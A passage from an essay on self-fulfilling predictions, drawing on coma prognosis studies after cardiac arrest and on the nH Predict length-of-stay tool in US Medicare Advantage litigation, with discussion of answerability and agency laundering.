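The methods above check for harm after a model is in use. Another approach is to build a model that predicts each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. For the fast-growing group, it would forecast 40% survival with radiotherapy and 10% without. Suppose the slow-growing group has an 80% chance of survival either way. A centre that wanted to spare half its patients the side effects would then withhold treatment from the slow-growing group, and overall survival would remain at 60%. Doctors using the original model treated the same number of patients, but 30 more patients died.

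The centre couldn't have built this model from its own records because it had given every patient radiotherapy, so it had no data on what happened to patients without it. The records lacked what statisticians call positivity, which requires that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each option. Records from a hospital where treatment varied might help, but only if researchers know why it varied. If doctors there gave radiotherapy mainly to patients who were fitter in ways that no one recorded, the treatment would look better than it is. Treated and untreated patients must be comparable once researchers have allowed for the recorded differences, a requirement called exchangeability.

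These models are also hard to check, because each patient receives only one of the options. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty. It evaluates its model's predictions mainly by assuming that its estimates of the treatment effects are correct, which is circular. Another method avoids the circularity but requires positivity and exchangeability, and the study's data supported neither. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind over ordinary outcome prediction, but still regard a randomised trial as the best test of whether using one helps patients.

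### Whether only the harm matters

A sceptic might say that self-fulfilment is not what makes a prediction bad. The radiotherapy model is bad because 30 extra patients die, and their deaths would be just as bad if a mislabelled drug had caused them. If a self-fulfilling prediction leads to a good outcome, nothing seems wrong with it. King and Mertens raise this objection, noting that most critics of self-fulfilling predictions object to their consequences and don't explain what else is wrong with them.

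Deaths caused by a self-fulfilling forecast are no worse than deaths caused by an ordinary error, but people are less likely to stop them. Suppose two hospitals withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours. The first relies on a model that forecasts 40% survival without treatment, and the second relies on one that forecasts 10%. In both hospitals 10% survive, so the harm is the same. The first hospital soon discovers that its model is badly wrong and has a reason to start treating these patients again. The second finds that its forecasts are accurate, and could go on withholding treatment for years.

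Forecasting errors can be concealed in many ways, but those concealed by a self-fulfilling prediction are harder to notice than those concealed by missing records. A hospital that loses track of its patients after discharge won't notice when they die, but it has a chance of realising that it doesn't know what happened to them. A self-fulfilling prediction produces records that seem to support it, so the standard remedies of collecting more outcomes, checking accuracy more often and retraining the model would only increase the hospital's confidence in it. People who know that a prediction may be self-fulfilling can instead collect evidence about patients whose care didn't depend on it.

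A self-fulfilling prediction can prevent people from learning even when it does not harm the person concerned. Suppose doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, and the patient dies but would have died with treatment too. The doctors learn nothing about whether treatment would have worked, although the death may seem to them to confirm the forecast. If they trust the next forecast more as a result, they may withhold treatment from a patient it would have saved. Good outcomes can hide mistakes in the same way. A school that sees its favoured pupils flourish has little reason to ask whether its test chose the right ones, or what the other pupils could have done with the same attention.

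The strength of this reply depends on what else people can compare the outcomes with. The radiotherapy centre has its old records, so anyone who checked would see that 60% of patients used to survive. If it also had a holdout group, self-fulfilment would hide very little, and the sceptic would be nearly right that only the harm is left to discuss. The sceptic's question is harder to answer where doctors have long withdrawn life support from patients with a poor prognosis, because there may be no earlier period for comparison.

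## Evidence from coma and cardiac arrest

Many people resuscitated after cardiac arrest remain in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Most of those who recover well wake within three or four days. If a patient has not woken by then, doctors estimate the chance of regaining consciousness, and they and the family use that estimate to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient nearly always dies. Hospitals that routinely withdraw life support when the estimate is poor therefore have few records of how such patients fare when it is continued.

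### How a death confirms the prognosis

Doctors base the prognosis on several tests. They check whether the pupils react to light and whether the eyes blink when something touches them. They record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) and measure the blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. They may also stimulate a nerve in the arm and look for a response in the brain, known as a somatosensory evoked potential.

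In *Burying our mistakes*, Graham (2020) uses this last test to explain the problem. Studies have linked a missing response on both sides of the brain to a poor outcome. But in many of those studies doctors could withdraw life support, so some patients may have died because it was withdrawn. Doctors who read the studies may then become more willing to withdraw life support when the response is missing, which strengthens the link in later studies.

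Suppose a test gives a bad result for 100 comatose patients and a good result for another 100. With continued treatment, 10 of the first group and 50 of the second would recover. The false positive rate, meaning the share of recovering patients who had a bad result, would be 10 out of 60, or 17%, which is far too high for a decision about life support. Now suppose doctors withdraw life support from everyone with a bad result. All 100 die, so the only patients who recover are the 50 with a good result. The test appears to produce no false positives because doctors acted on every bad result. A model trained on these records, with every death labelled as a poor outcome, will predict certain death for anyone with a bad result.

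Doctors' own judgement can go wrong in the same way. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, note that doctors become experts by comparing their expectations with what happens to their patients. A death after withdrawal of life support seems to confirm that the prognosis was right. The paper also cites earlier research finding that simply warning doctors about bias doesn't work.

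Between 2010 and 2022, the researchers' hospital in Pittsburgh treated 2,391 patients who met the study's criteria and were comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. Another 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest. If doctors had continued treating the 867, the share of all patients with a good outcome would have been 26% if none of them recovered and 62% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't work out from the recorded outcomes where between them the share would have been.

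### Estimates of lost recoveries

The best-known estimates concern patients who lose life support within 72 hours, which is earlier than guidelines advise. Graham cites one from North America, according to which 26% of these patients would otherwise have survived, 64% of them with a good recovery. That would amount to about 2,300 avoidable deaths a year in the United States, including nearly 1,500 people who would have recovered well. (Graham describes the patients as having brain injuries, but all of them had had cardiac arrests.)

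That estimate comes from comparing 916 patients whose doctors withdrew life support early with 916 similar patients whose doctors didn't. In the second group, 25% survived and 16% recovered well. Some patients in that group had life support withdrawn later, which would make the estimate too low. But the study lacked detailed information about the patients' neurological condition in hospital. If doctors had withdrawn life support early from the patients with the worst brain injuries, the estimate would be too high.

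*Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* (2019) reports a similar result for 2,688 patients at 24 hospitals. Doctors withdrew life support early from 459 of them, and all 459 died. Among matched patients, 21% had a good outcome. A statistical model predicted that 19% of the 459, or about 87 people, would have had a good outcome without early withdrawal. Early withdrawal was more common in the United States even after the researchers allowed for differences such as age and heart rhythm, which suggests that the decision depends on local practice as well as the patient's condition.

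#### Asking experts

Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 international experts, who met by video in groups of three or four to review the 867 deaths after withdrawal and the 564 from organ failure or a further arrest. The experts saw each patient's clinical details, brain scans and EEG recordings. Each then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 of the 1,431 cases (64%), and every expert did so in 227 cases (16%).

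This doesn't mean that 64% of the patients would have recovered. If each of the 913 had a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%, and there were only 18 patients to whom every expert gave a chance of at least 10%. The 64% also depends on the size of the groups, because a larger group is more likely to include an optimist. It also covers patients who died of organ failure or another arrest, whom the researchers included because doctors may have withheld treatments such as dialysis.

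In 48% of cases, some experts put the chance of recovery below 1% and others put it at 1% or higher. A family's decision could therefore depend on which expert they happened to meet.

The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained without finding out what would have happened to patients like these. As a check, the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The experts typically put these patients' chance of recovery above 50%, and never at 25% or lower. This is reassuring about estimates for patients who are visibly recovering, but estimates for those who died can't be checked in a similar way.

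### Patients whose life support continued

Countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support provide a more direct comparison. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 497 patients from two international trials with patients in South Korea and Italy whose life support was not withdrawn. Doctors had withdrawn life support from the 497 patients more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis.

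For each patient, the researchers calculated a propensity score, the estimated probability of withdrawal of life support given features such as age, heart rhythm and the time until circulation returned. They paired patients who had similar scores and the same number of unfavourable signs from the 2021 European guidelines. Under those guidelines, a poor outcome is considered likely when a patient has at least two of the signs. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

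| Matched patients | Good outcome, life support withdrawn | Good outcome, Korean or Italian patients | Survival with severe disability, Korean or Italian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korea (133 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italy (69 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korea (298 pairs) | 1 | 55 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Any number of signs, Italy (166 pairs) | 0 | 43 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

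For patients with at least two unfavourable signs, the results support the guidelines. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients in this group, including those the researchers couldn't match, had a good outcome. The true rate of good outcomes could still be as high as about 0.7%, but with that many patients it is unlikely to be much higher.

The results are much less reassuring for the other patients from whom doctors withdrew life support, nearly 40% of the 497. The study's abstract reports good outcomes in 18% to 26% of matched patients with an uncertain prognosis, but those percentages are shares of all the matched patients, including the ones with two or more signs, none of whom did well. In Korea, 150 of the 298 matched patients had at least two signs, so all 55 good outcomes came from the remaining 148, a rate of 37%. The same calculation for Italy gives 43 out of 94, or 46%.

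#### What matching can't rule out

These rates probably overstate how many of the patients who died would have recovered. The matching didn't account for how long patients had been in a coma. For half of the patients whose life support was withdrawn, this happened 143 hours or more after the arrest, when they were presumably still unconscious. A Korean patient of the same age, with the same heart rhythm and number of unfavourable signs, might have woken days earlier. Someone still unconscious on the sixth day has a worse outlook than the Korean patient had on the third.

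Matching makes two groups alike only in the features that researchers have recorded and included. Doctors may have withdrawn life support because a patient looked frailer than her records suggest, in which case the matched patients would be too healthy for a fair comparison. Or they may have withdrawn it because her family said she would never have wanted to live with a serious disability. That reason has nothing to do with her chance of recovery, but her death would still look like the result of a prognosis. A larger sample wouldn't solve either problem, because it would lack the same information.

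The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who don't withdraw life support may still treat a patient less intensively if they think the case is hopeless. If Korean and Italian doctors did this, some of their patients with two or more signs may have died for lack of treatment, so even the zero in the table could be partly self-fulfilling.

#### A German cohort

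In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. They excluded 39 patients whose life support was withdrawn within four weeks and 9 whom they couldn't trace a year later, leaving 101. After 12 months, 33 had a good outcome, 25 were alive with a worse one, and 43 had died.

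Of the 15 patients with at least two bad test results in the first week, one recovered well. That patient had absent reflexes and a highly abnormal EEG, but neither result was still bad in the second week. Sixteen patients had at least two bad results by day 14, and none recovered well.

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. With no false positives among only 33 patients with good outcomes, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 11%. In an international survey, medical professionals were comfortable with a rate of no more than 0.1% when deciding whether to withdraw life support. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 3,000 patients with good outcomes and no false positives among them.

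Excluding the 39 patients also removed many of those with the worst test results. Among the excluded patients who had the nerve-stimulation test, 48% showed no response, compared with 7% of the patients who stayed in the study and had a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors had withdrawn life support from people who were beyond recovery. That is plausible, but if a few patients with such bad results can recover, excluding the group makes the study likely to miss them.

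#### Traumatic brain injury

The same difficulty affects patients with severe head injuries. In *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, a study of two Dutch trauma centres, 29% of patients died in hospital, and 71% of those deaths followed withdrawal of treatment. Graham cites a review of 189 patients who arrived at hospital with the lowest possible score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard measure of consciousness. Despite their poor prognosis, 13% had a good functional outcome six months later.

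Practice also varies widely. Graham cites a study of six Canadian trauma centres in which the proportion of withdrawals made within three days ranged from 30% to 93%. In a survey he describes, 455 specialists considered the same hypothetical patient. About a third thought the outcome would be unfavourable, a third disagreed, and the rest were neutral. If hospitals differ this much in how they treat similar patients, a model trained at one will partly predict what the doctors there do.

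### What the guidelines ask for

According to Goetze and colleagues, international guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making a prognosis and to combine several kinds of evidence, including a clinical examination, electrical tests, blood tests and brain scans. Under the 2021 European guidelines, doctors should keep observing and reassessing patients whose prognosis is still uncertain.

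The delay gives patients time to wake. In Pittsburgh, half of the patients who recovered had woken by 47 hours, but a quarter took more than 91 hours, so 72 hours is a minimum wait. A quarter of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological prognosis came within the first 37 hours. Repeating the tests also reduces misleading signs of a poor outcome. Among the German patients who recovered, 18% had absent reflexes when doctors first tested them, compared with 3% at the last test within two weeks. For highly abnormal EEGs, the share fell from 10% to zero.

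Requiring two bad results protects patients from a fault in a single test, but it protects them less if one cause can affect both tests. Lingering sedation, for example, can suppress both a patient's responses and the brain's electrical activity. Combining tests also does not remove the bias if researchers validated all of them on patients whose doctors had acted on the results. The Korean and Italian data are valuable because they come from patients for whom a bad result rarely led doctors to withdraw life support.

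Safeguards often include blinding, but its effect depends on who is blinded and to what. The protocol for a trial of temperature control, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), requires that the doctor who makes the prognosis not know which treatment the patient received and make no recommendation about withdrawing life support. The blinding prevents opinions about the treatment from biasing the prognosis. But the doctors treating the patient can still act on the prognosis, so it can still lead to the patient's death.

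To test a prognostic sign properly, researchers would have to hide it from the doctors and family who decide about life support. Goetze and colleagues couldn't do this because the tests were part of routine care. Hiding a result is easier to justify for a new test of unknown value than for one that doctors already trust, which is a reason to run blinded studies before a test becomes routine.

Safeguards also help only if doctors follow them. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* examines Japanese patients resuscitated with a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs. Doctors most often decided to withdraw life-sustaining treatment on the first day, and most gave a poor neurological prognosis as the reason. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that, in a German cohort,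 doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was uncertain, although the guidelines recommend waiting in such cases.

### Training a model on better records

The simplest way to keep these deaths from biasing a model is to train it on patients who didn't lose life support. Goetze and colleagues did this on a small scale with a regression model that predicted a poor outcome from age, EEG, reflexes and neuron-specific enolase. They had complete data for 74 patients. In cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of its training, the AUC was 0.888. It rose to 0.925 when they added each patient's best score in the first two weeks on the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, a structured assessment of how patients respond to sounds, sights and touch.

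The researchers then applied the model to 30 of the patients they had excluded because of early withdrawal of treatment. It predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of them. The clearest exception was a 36-year-old with a predicted chance of 20%. They suggest that serious illnesses affecting other organs explain the decision to withdraw this patient's treatment.

The predictions are some evidence that doctors were not withdrawing life support from patients with good prospects. But they rely on the assumption that a test result indicates the same prognosis for the excluded patients as for those in the training data, although the excluded patients' results were often much worse. Nobody can check the predictions, because the excluded patients died after doctors withdrew life support.

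Elmer and colleagues suggest that expert estimates could eventually be built into prognostic models. Researchers could use the experts' estimates of what would have happened with continued treatment, instead of labelling every death after withdrawal as a poor outcome. A model could then distinguish patients whom every expert considered beyond recovery from those the experts disagreed about. But the estimates would carry into the model any pessimism the experts had learned from earlier withdrawals. Elmer and colleagues also warn that averaging the views of experts who reason in fundamentally different ways may produce a meaningless number.

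New studies could also provide better data. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a study of early prognosis within a larger trial. Under the trial's protocol, doctors should not withdraw life support for neurological reasons alone in the first 72 hours. If they comply, an early test result can't lead to a withdrawal on the first day. It could still influence the decision on the fourth day if the doctors remember it, so the study will reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

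### Whether self-fulfilment makes withdrawal wrong

Mayli Mertens, who co-wrote the account of self-fulfilling prophecy used earlier, applies it to coma in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021). She imagines Chris, an unconscious patient who dies after doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. If he would otherwise have recovered, his death is a tragedy. But Mertens argues that the case matters even if he would have died anyway, because his doctors can't tell whether he would have recovered.

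This problem is especially troubling when tests are new. Doctors sometimes have to rely on experimental evidence because nothing better is available, and they expect later studies to reveal its mistakes. Those studies can't do that if doctors withdraw life support after every bad result.

But Chris's doctors have a duty to him as well as to future patients. Suppose he had told his family that he would refuse weeks on a ventilator for a small chance of recovery. Keeping him alive to find out whether the test was right would use him as a research subject against his wishes. Elmer and colleagues accept that families can ethically choose to withdraw life support even when they believe recovery is possible, for instance because they doubt the patient would accept the resulting quality of life.

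These positions are compatible, because withdrawing life support can be right for Chris even though his death is poor evidence about the test. Some self-fulfilment is unavoidable unless doctors treat every patient until death or recovery, since stopping treatment under uncertainty helps to bring about the predicted death. But by Mertens's argument, doctors shouldn't count such a death as a success for the test, and if they tell the next family that nobody with this result has ever survived, they should add that doctors withdrew life support from most of those patients.

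Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that if life support had continued for all 497 patients, between 85 and 88 would have had a good outcome, and between 61 and 95 would have survived with severe disability. For the 303 patients with at least two unfavourable signs, they estimate no good outcomes and 69 survivors with severe disability. Withdrawal is therefore much easier to defend for this group, particularly if the patient would have considered life with severe disability worse than death. When a patient's prognosis is uncertain, the family needs to know that withdrawal may prevent a good recovery.

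Graham proposes giving aggressive treatment first when the prognosis is uncertain and the patient's wishes are unknown. Doctors would then withdraw life support, including artificial nutrition and hydration, once it became clear that the patient wouldn't reach a condition he or she would find acceptable. Families' fear of missing their only chance to prevent a life the patient would have hated contributes to many early withdrawals. Withdrawing a ventilator soon after a brain injury usually leads to a quick death, but the patient may later be able to breathe unaided. Graham argues that families could wait without losing that chance if they knew that doctors would be willing to stop treatment later.

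This depends on whether doctors would be willing to withdraw nutrition. Where law or custom prevents them, families would face the risk that Graham wants to remove. Waiting also never produces certainty. According to figures he cites, adults in a vegetative state after a severe head injury have a 33% chance of recovery in the first three months, 13% between three and six months, and 6% between six and twelve. A family that waits six months before agreeing to withdrawal will have much better evidence than one that decides on the second day, but after the patient dies, they still won't be able to find out whether he or she would have been among the 6%.

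## People and institutions that gain when a prediction comes true

The doctors in the coma studies had nothing obvious to gain when a patient died as predicted. A reward for accuracy gives a person or institution something to gain when a prediction comes true. This creates moral hazard in the strict sense if they can influence the outcome without the knowledge of whoever gives the reward, and if other people bear the harm.

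The problem is much smaller when other people can easily notice the forecaster influencing the outcome, or when the forecaster doesn't gain from it. A taxi driver who has bet that a journey will take an hour can drive slowly, but the passenger will notice. Someone who predicts a miserable holiday and then makes it miserable by sulking mostly harms himself.

American health insurance offers a well-documented case in which to look for all four. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, and the companies that use the estimate also decide how long to pay for that care.

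### How ending payment can make a date correct

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over, typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. More than half of those eligible for Medicare now belong to Medicare Advantage plans instead. The government pays the private insurers that run these plans a fixed amount for each member, and they must cover at least the same care. An insurer therefore keeps more of the money when a member's stay is shorter.

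According to Ross and Herman's (2023) articles for the health news outlet STAT, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients to produce an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. Its maker, naviHealth, managed patients' care for insurers in return for a share of the savings. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

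naviHealth's algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, naviHealth client Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. She stayed for over three more weeks and spent her life savings. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed the money.

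Walter's stay showed that the estimate was wrong, but only because she found a way to pay. Suppose 100 patients each need 25 days and the tool predicts 17. If the insurer pays for all 25 days, every prediction is wrong by eight days. If it stops paying on day 17, perhaps 80 patients go home that day because they can't afford to stay, and 20 remain until day 25 at their own expense. The average error falls to 1.6 days. If the insurer counts only the days it paid for, the error is zero for all 100 patients, including the 20 who stayed until day 25.

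Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay is not a biological variable. It depends on whether patients have family to help them, whether their homes have stairs, and what they can afford. If the shortened stays in the example entered the database, the tool would learn that patients like these go home after about 17 days, and the company could truthfully tell the next family that. naviHealth said the database includes other Medicare Advantage members but declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell how many of the recorded stays ended because an insurer stopped paying.

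### Targets for staying close to the prediction

Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that set performance goals for naviHealth's case managers, who follow patients through their stay and recommend whether it should continue. In 2022 the goal was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 within less than 1%. The company calculated the figure across a group of patients, so ten patients predicted to stay a total of 100 days could stay 101.

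That leaves little room for a patient who recovers slowly. If the average prediction is 17 days, a case manager needs about 47 patients to build up an allowance of eight extra days, and one difficult case would use all of it. One case manager had 27 patients when Ross and Herman observed the work, and had recently had 40.

Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet goals that included length of stay, and for missing paperwork deadlines. Another former case manager said that after the takeover the algorithm became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

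UnitedHealth says naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees an incentive to do so. It says medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson described the 1% target as one of several measures, based on company-wide data, that the company did not apply to any individual patient's care. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, another spokesperson says the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

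The target's existence is well supported, because it appears in the company's documents and the spokesperson discussed it without denying it. The evidence about how strictly managers enforced it comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous and at least one of them dismissed. UnitedHealth's denial does not directly contradict their accounts, because case managers who prepare the files can be under pressure to recommend refusal even if a physician signs every one, so the prediction can still influence the decision.

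### What the Senate and the courts have established

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, refused 10.9% of advance requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The company's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 was nine times its 2019 rate.

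These figures cover patients who asked to enter a facility, while the target for case managers applied to patients already in one. The evidence about admissions does include a January 2022 presentation that shows a care coordinator using nH Predict to choose where a hospital patient should go next. But the report calls the refusals troubling whether technology or human discretion produced them, which leaves open how much the tool contributed.

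The main lawsuit began in November 2023, when the estate of Gene Lokken and others sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth on behalf of a proposed class of members. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of members' insurance agreements. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced several of the claims, but he let the contract claims proceed. Those claims rest on UnitedHealth's statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

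The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The company must also produce records of the savings it expected from acquiring naviHealth, and of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended whether care should continue. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The order cites the Senate report as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate more than doubled after it began using nH Predict, but the increase may have other causes. The court deferred the question of whether the tool decides coverage.

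The plaintiffs also have to show what the alleged breach cost them. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid because their premiums paid for a clinician review they didn't get. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The magistrate judge allowed the company to amend its defence at a hearing on 1 September 2026, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), and the company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later.

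No court has yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. In May, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). These dates may change because the court has asked both sides to propose extensions.

A verdict may still not settle whether the predictions were self-fulfilling. Even if every prediction was excellent, the plaintiffs could win by showing that software did work UnitedHealth had promised physicians would do, while UnitedHealth could win by showing that a physician made each decision, even if pressure to meet the predicted date influenced what the physicians read.

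### Whether the gain lay in accuracy or in savings

As Ross and Herman describe it, the 1% target penalised only stays that were too long, so a case manager could meet it even when the predictions were inaccurate. Suppose ten patients each have a predicted stay of ten days. If all of them leave after six days, every prediction is wrong by four days, and the case manager comfortably meets the target. If five leave after five days and the other five after fifteen, every prediction is wrong by five days, and she still meets it. A target for accuracy would have counted both results as failures.

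The 2023 target also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. If the company counted these stays like any others, a patient whose recovery went wrong and who went back to hospital after five days of a predicted 20 would have improved the case manager's figures, allowing her other patients 15 more days in total.

NaviHealth publicised how much money it saved but, according to Ross and Herman, had published no scientific study of how well nH Predict performed in practice. KFF Health News describes claims of savings on naviHealth's website, and executives at naviHealth's parent company reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care in a 2022 paper. Ross and Herman estimated that UnitedHealth saved several hundred million dollars a year, but the company declined to comment on that figure.

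Insurers had the same motive with or without this tool. The Senate report describes a predictive model that CVS, another large insurer, tested for hospital admissions. One version, built to approve as many requests as possible, threatened profits because it approved cases the company thought it should refuse. Later documents called such approvals "mistakes".

For decades, nursing homes had the opposite incentive because they made more money by keeping patients longer, and they sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. A nursing home using a tool that predicted long stays could have made those predictions come true just as easily. One former case manager supported nH Predict because most patients want to go home, where their risk of infection is lower. So a patient leaving on the predicted date is not in itself evidence of harm.

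nH Predict meets three of the conditions for strict moral hazard reasonably well. UnitedHealth could influence how long patients stayed. Medicare paid it a fixed sum and couldn't easily see whether a particular stay had ended because the patient recovered. Patients bore most of the cost, although an insurer that also covers hospital care loses money if a patient has to be readmitted. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, went to hospital the day after naviHealth's third refusal sent him home, and spent three weeks there with meningitis.

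The nH Predict case doesn't clearly meet the condition that accuracy is rewarded. UnitedHealth gained when patients left early, whether or not anyone had predicted it. The case is therefore good evidence that an institution can profit by acting on a prediction, but much weaker evidence that institutions make predictions come true in order to look accurate.

The case managers also differed from the agent in the economists' model, whose employer can't see the work. Managers at naviHealth logged and audited the case managers' conversations with patients. If the case managers shortened stays to meet the target, they were doing what their employer wanted.

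The prediction gave the company a justification that a simple limit of 17 days would not have provided. A training document told case managers what to say if a nurse objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave. They were to explain that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients, adjusted for severity, and the document added, "Why would this patient be any different?" That reply is more persuasive if the tool has a good record, and each patient who leaves on the predicted date improves the record. Accuracy could therefore be worth money to the company even though its staff had no accuracy target.

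### When nobody has to answer for the outcome

If a patient goes home too early and comes to harm, the people who predicted the length of stay can say that they only made an estimate, and those who used the prediction can say that they only relied on the best estimate available. King and Mertens argue that both replies can be sincere. The predictor sees her job as describing the future, and the user sees the predicted outcome as a fact to plan around, so neither thinks of herself as causing it.

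King and Mertens draw on the philosopher Angela Smith's idea of answerability. A person is answerable for an outcome if it makes sense to ask her for reasons that might justify bringing it about. Someone who never realised she was bringing it about has no such reasons to give. This problem can arise with only two people, each of whom fully understands her own task, so it differs from the familiar problem of dividing blame among many contributors.

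Organisations can widen this gap by separating the two tasks. King and Mertens criticise a *Harvard Business Review* article that advises companies to keep their statisticians apart from the managers who use the results. They prefer more coordination, with someone responsible for overseeing the whole process. They accept there is no quick fix and compare the problem to implicit bias. People may not be fully accountable for a bias they don't know they have, but they can try to become aware of it.

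What Ross and Herman report about naviHealth is hard to explain as an innocent misunderstanding. The company held its staff to a target for length of stay, so it must have believed that they could influence how long patients stayed. UnitedHealth also owned the tool, employed the physicians who reviewed the cases, and insured many of the patients, so it was well placed to see the whole process. A patient or a nursing home was more likely than either company to mistake the predicted date for an independent fact.

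### Making a prediction come true on purpose

King and Mertens think that a deliberately self-fulfilling prediction has to mislead someone. Suppose an insurer and all its patients know that the "predicted" discharge date is the day payment will stop. The date is then a rule about coverage rather than an attempt to find out how long recovery takes, so a patient who leaves on that day does not confirm a prediction. For the same reason, King and Mertens doubt that one person can both make a prediction and deliberately fulfil it, unless she deceives herself.

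The patient loses coverage on the same day whether the insurer calls that date a limit or an estimate, but the name has practical consequences. US courts and regulators restrict blanket limits on Medicare patients' care but allow insurers to use predictions to help with planning. An insurer would have to defend a limit, but if it calls the date an estimate, it can say, as naviHealth does, that the tool merely guides patients and their families.

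The argument also doesn't show that a deliberate scheme has to be small. A scheme could work even if hundreds of employees knew that the forecast was really a target, as long as a patient, a regulator or a customer still took it for a forecast. In strict moral hazard, that person would be whoever pays for accuracy.

A person can know that a prediction will influence its outcome without intending it to come true. Doctors who withdraw life support after a poor prognosis know that the patient will die, but King and Mertens point out that their purpose is to spare the patient an outcome that may be worse. Because these doctors understand what they are doing, others can ask them to justify it, which they could not ask of a predictor who thought she was only describing the future.

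Someone who deliberately makes a prediction come true and then denies any part in it is open to a more serious charge, which King and Mertens call "agency laundering". They take the term from a 2019 paper by Rubel, Castro and Pham. Agency laundering hides a person's part in a decision, for instance by presenting the decision as the finding of an algorithm, much as money laundering hides where money came from.

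The charge fits some of naviHealth's reported conduct better than it fits UnitedHealth's public defence. A case manager who answers a worried nurse by citing the algorithm's comparison with similar patients is presenting the company's decision as a fact about the patient. UnitedHealth says publicly that its physicians, not the algorithm, make the decisions. If that is true, the company has accepted responsibility for each refusal, and its physicians should be able to give medical reasons. If they approved refusals without properly reading the files, the company would be using their signatures to hide how it made the decision. Neither possibility has been proved in court, and the charge also requires evidence of intention.

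### What clinicians already have to answer for

A clinician who relies on a prediction is still responsible for her decision, because her job includes judging whether the prediction applies to the patient. Medicare's rules are similar. In 1987, a judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

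Suppose nH Predict predicts that a patient will need 13 days of skilled care, and on the 13th day she still needs two weeks of intravenous antibiotics. A physician who ends her coverage has to explain why she no longer needs skilled care, and citing the prediction isn't enough. A doctor has the same duty when withdrawing life support after a poor prognosis, or when pressing a patient to choose the treatment a model predicted. The doctor is answerable in each of these cases, whether or not the developer is too.

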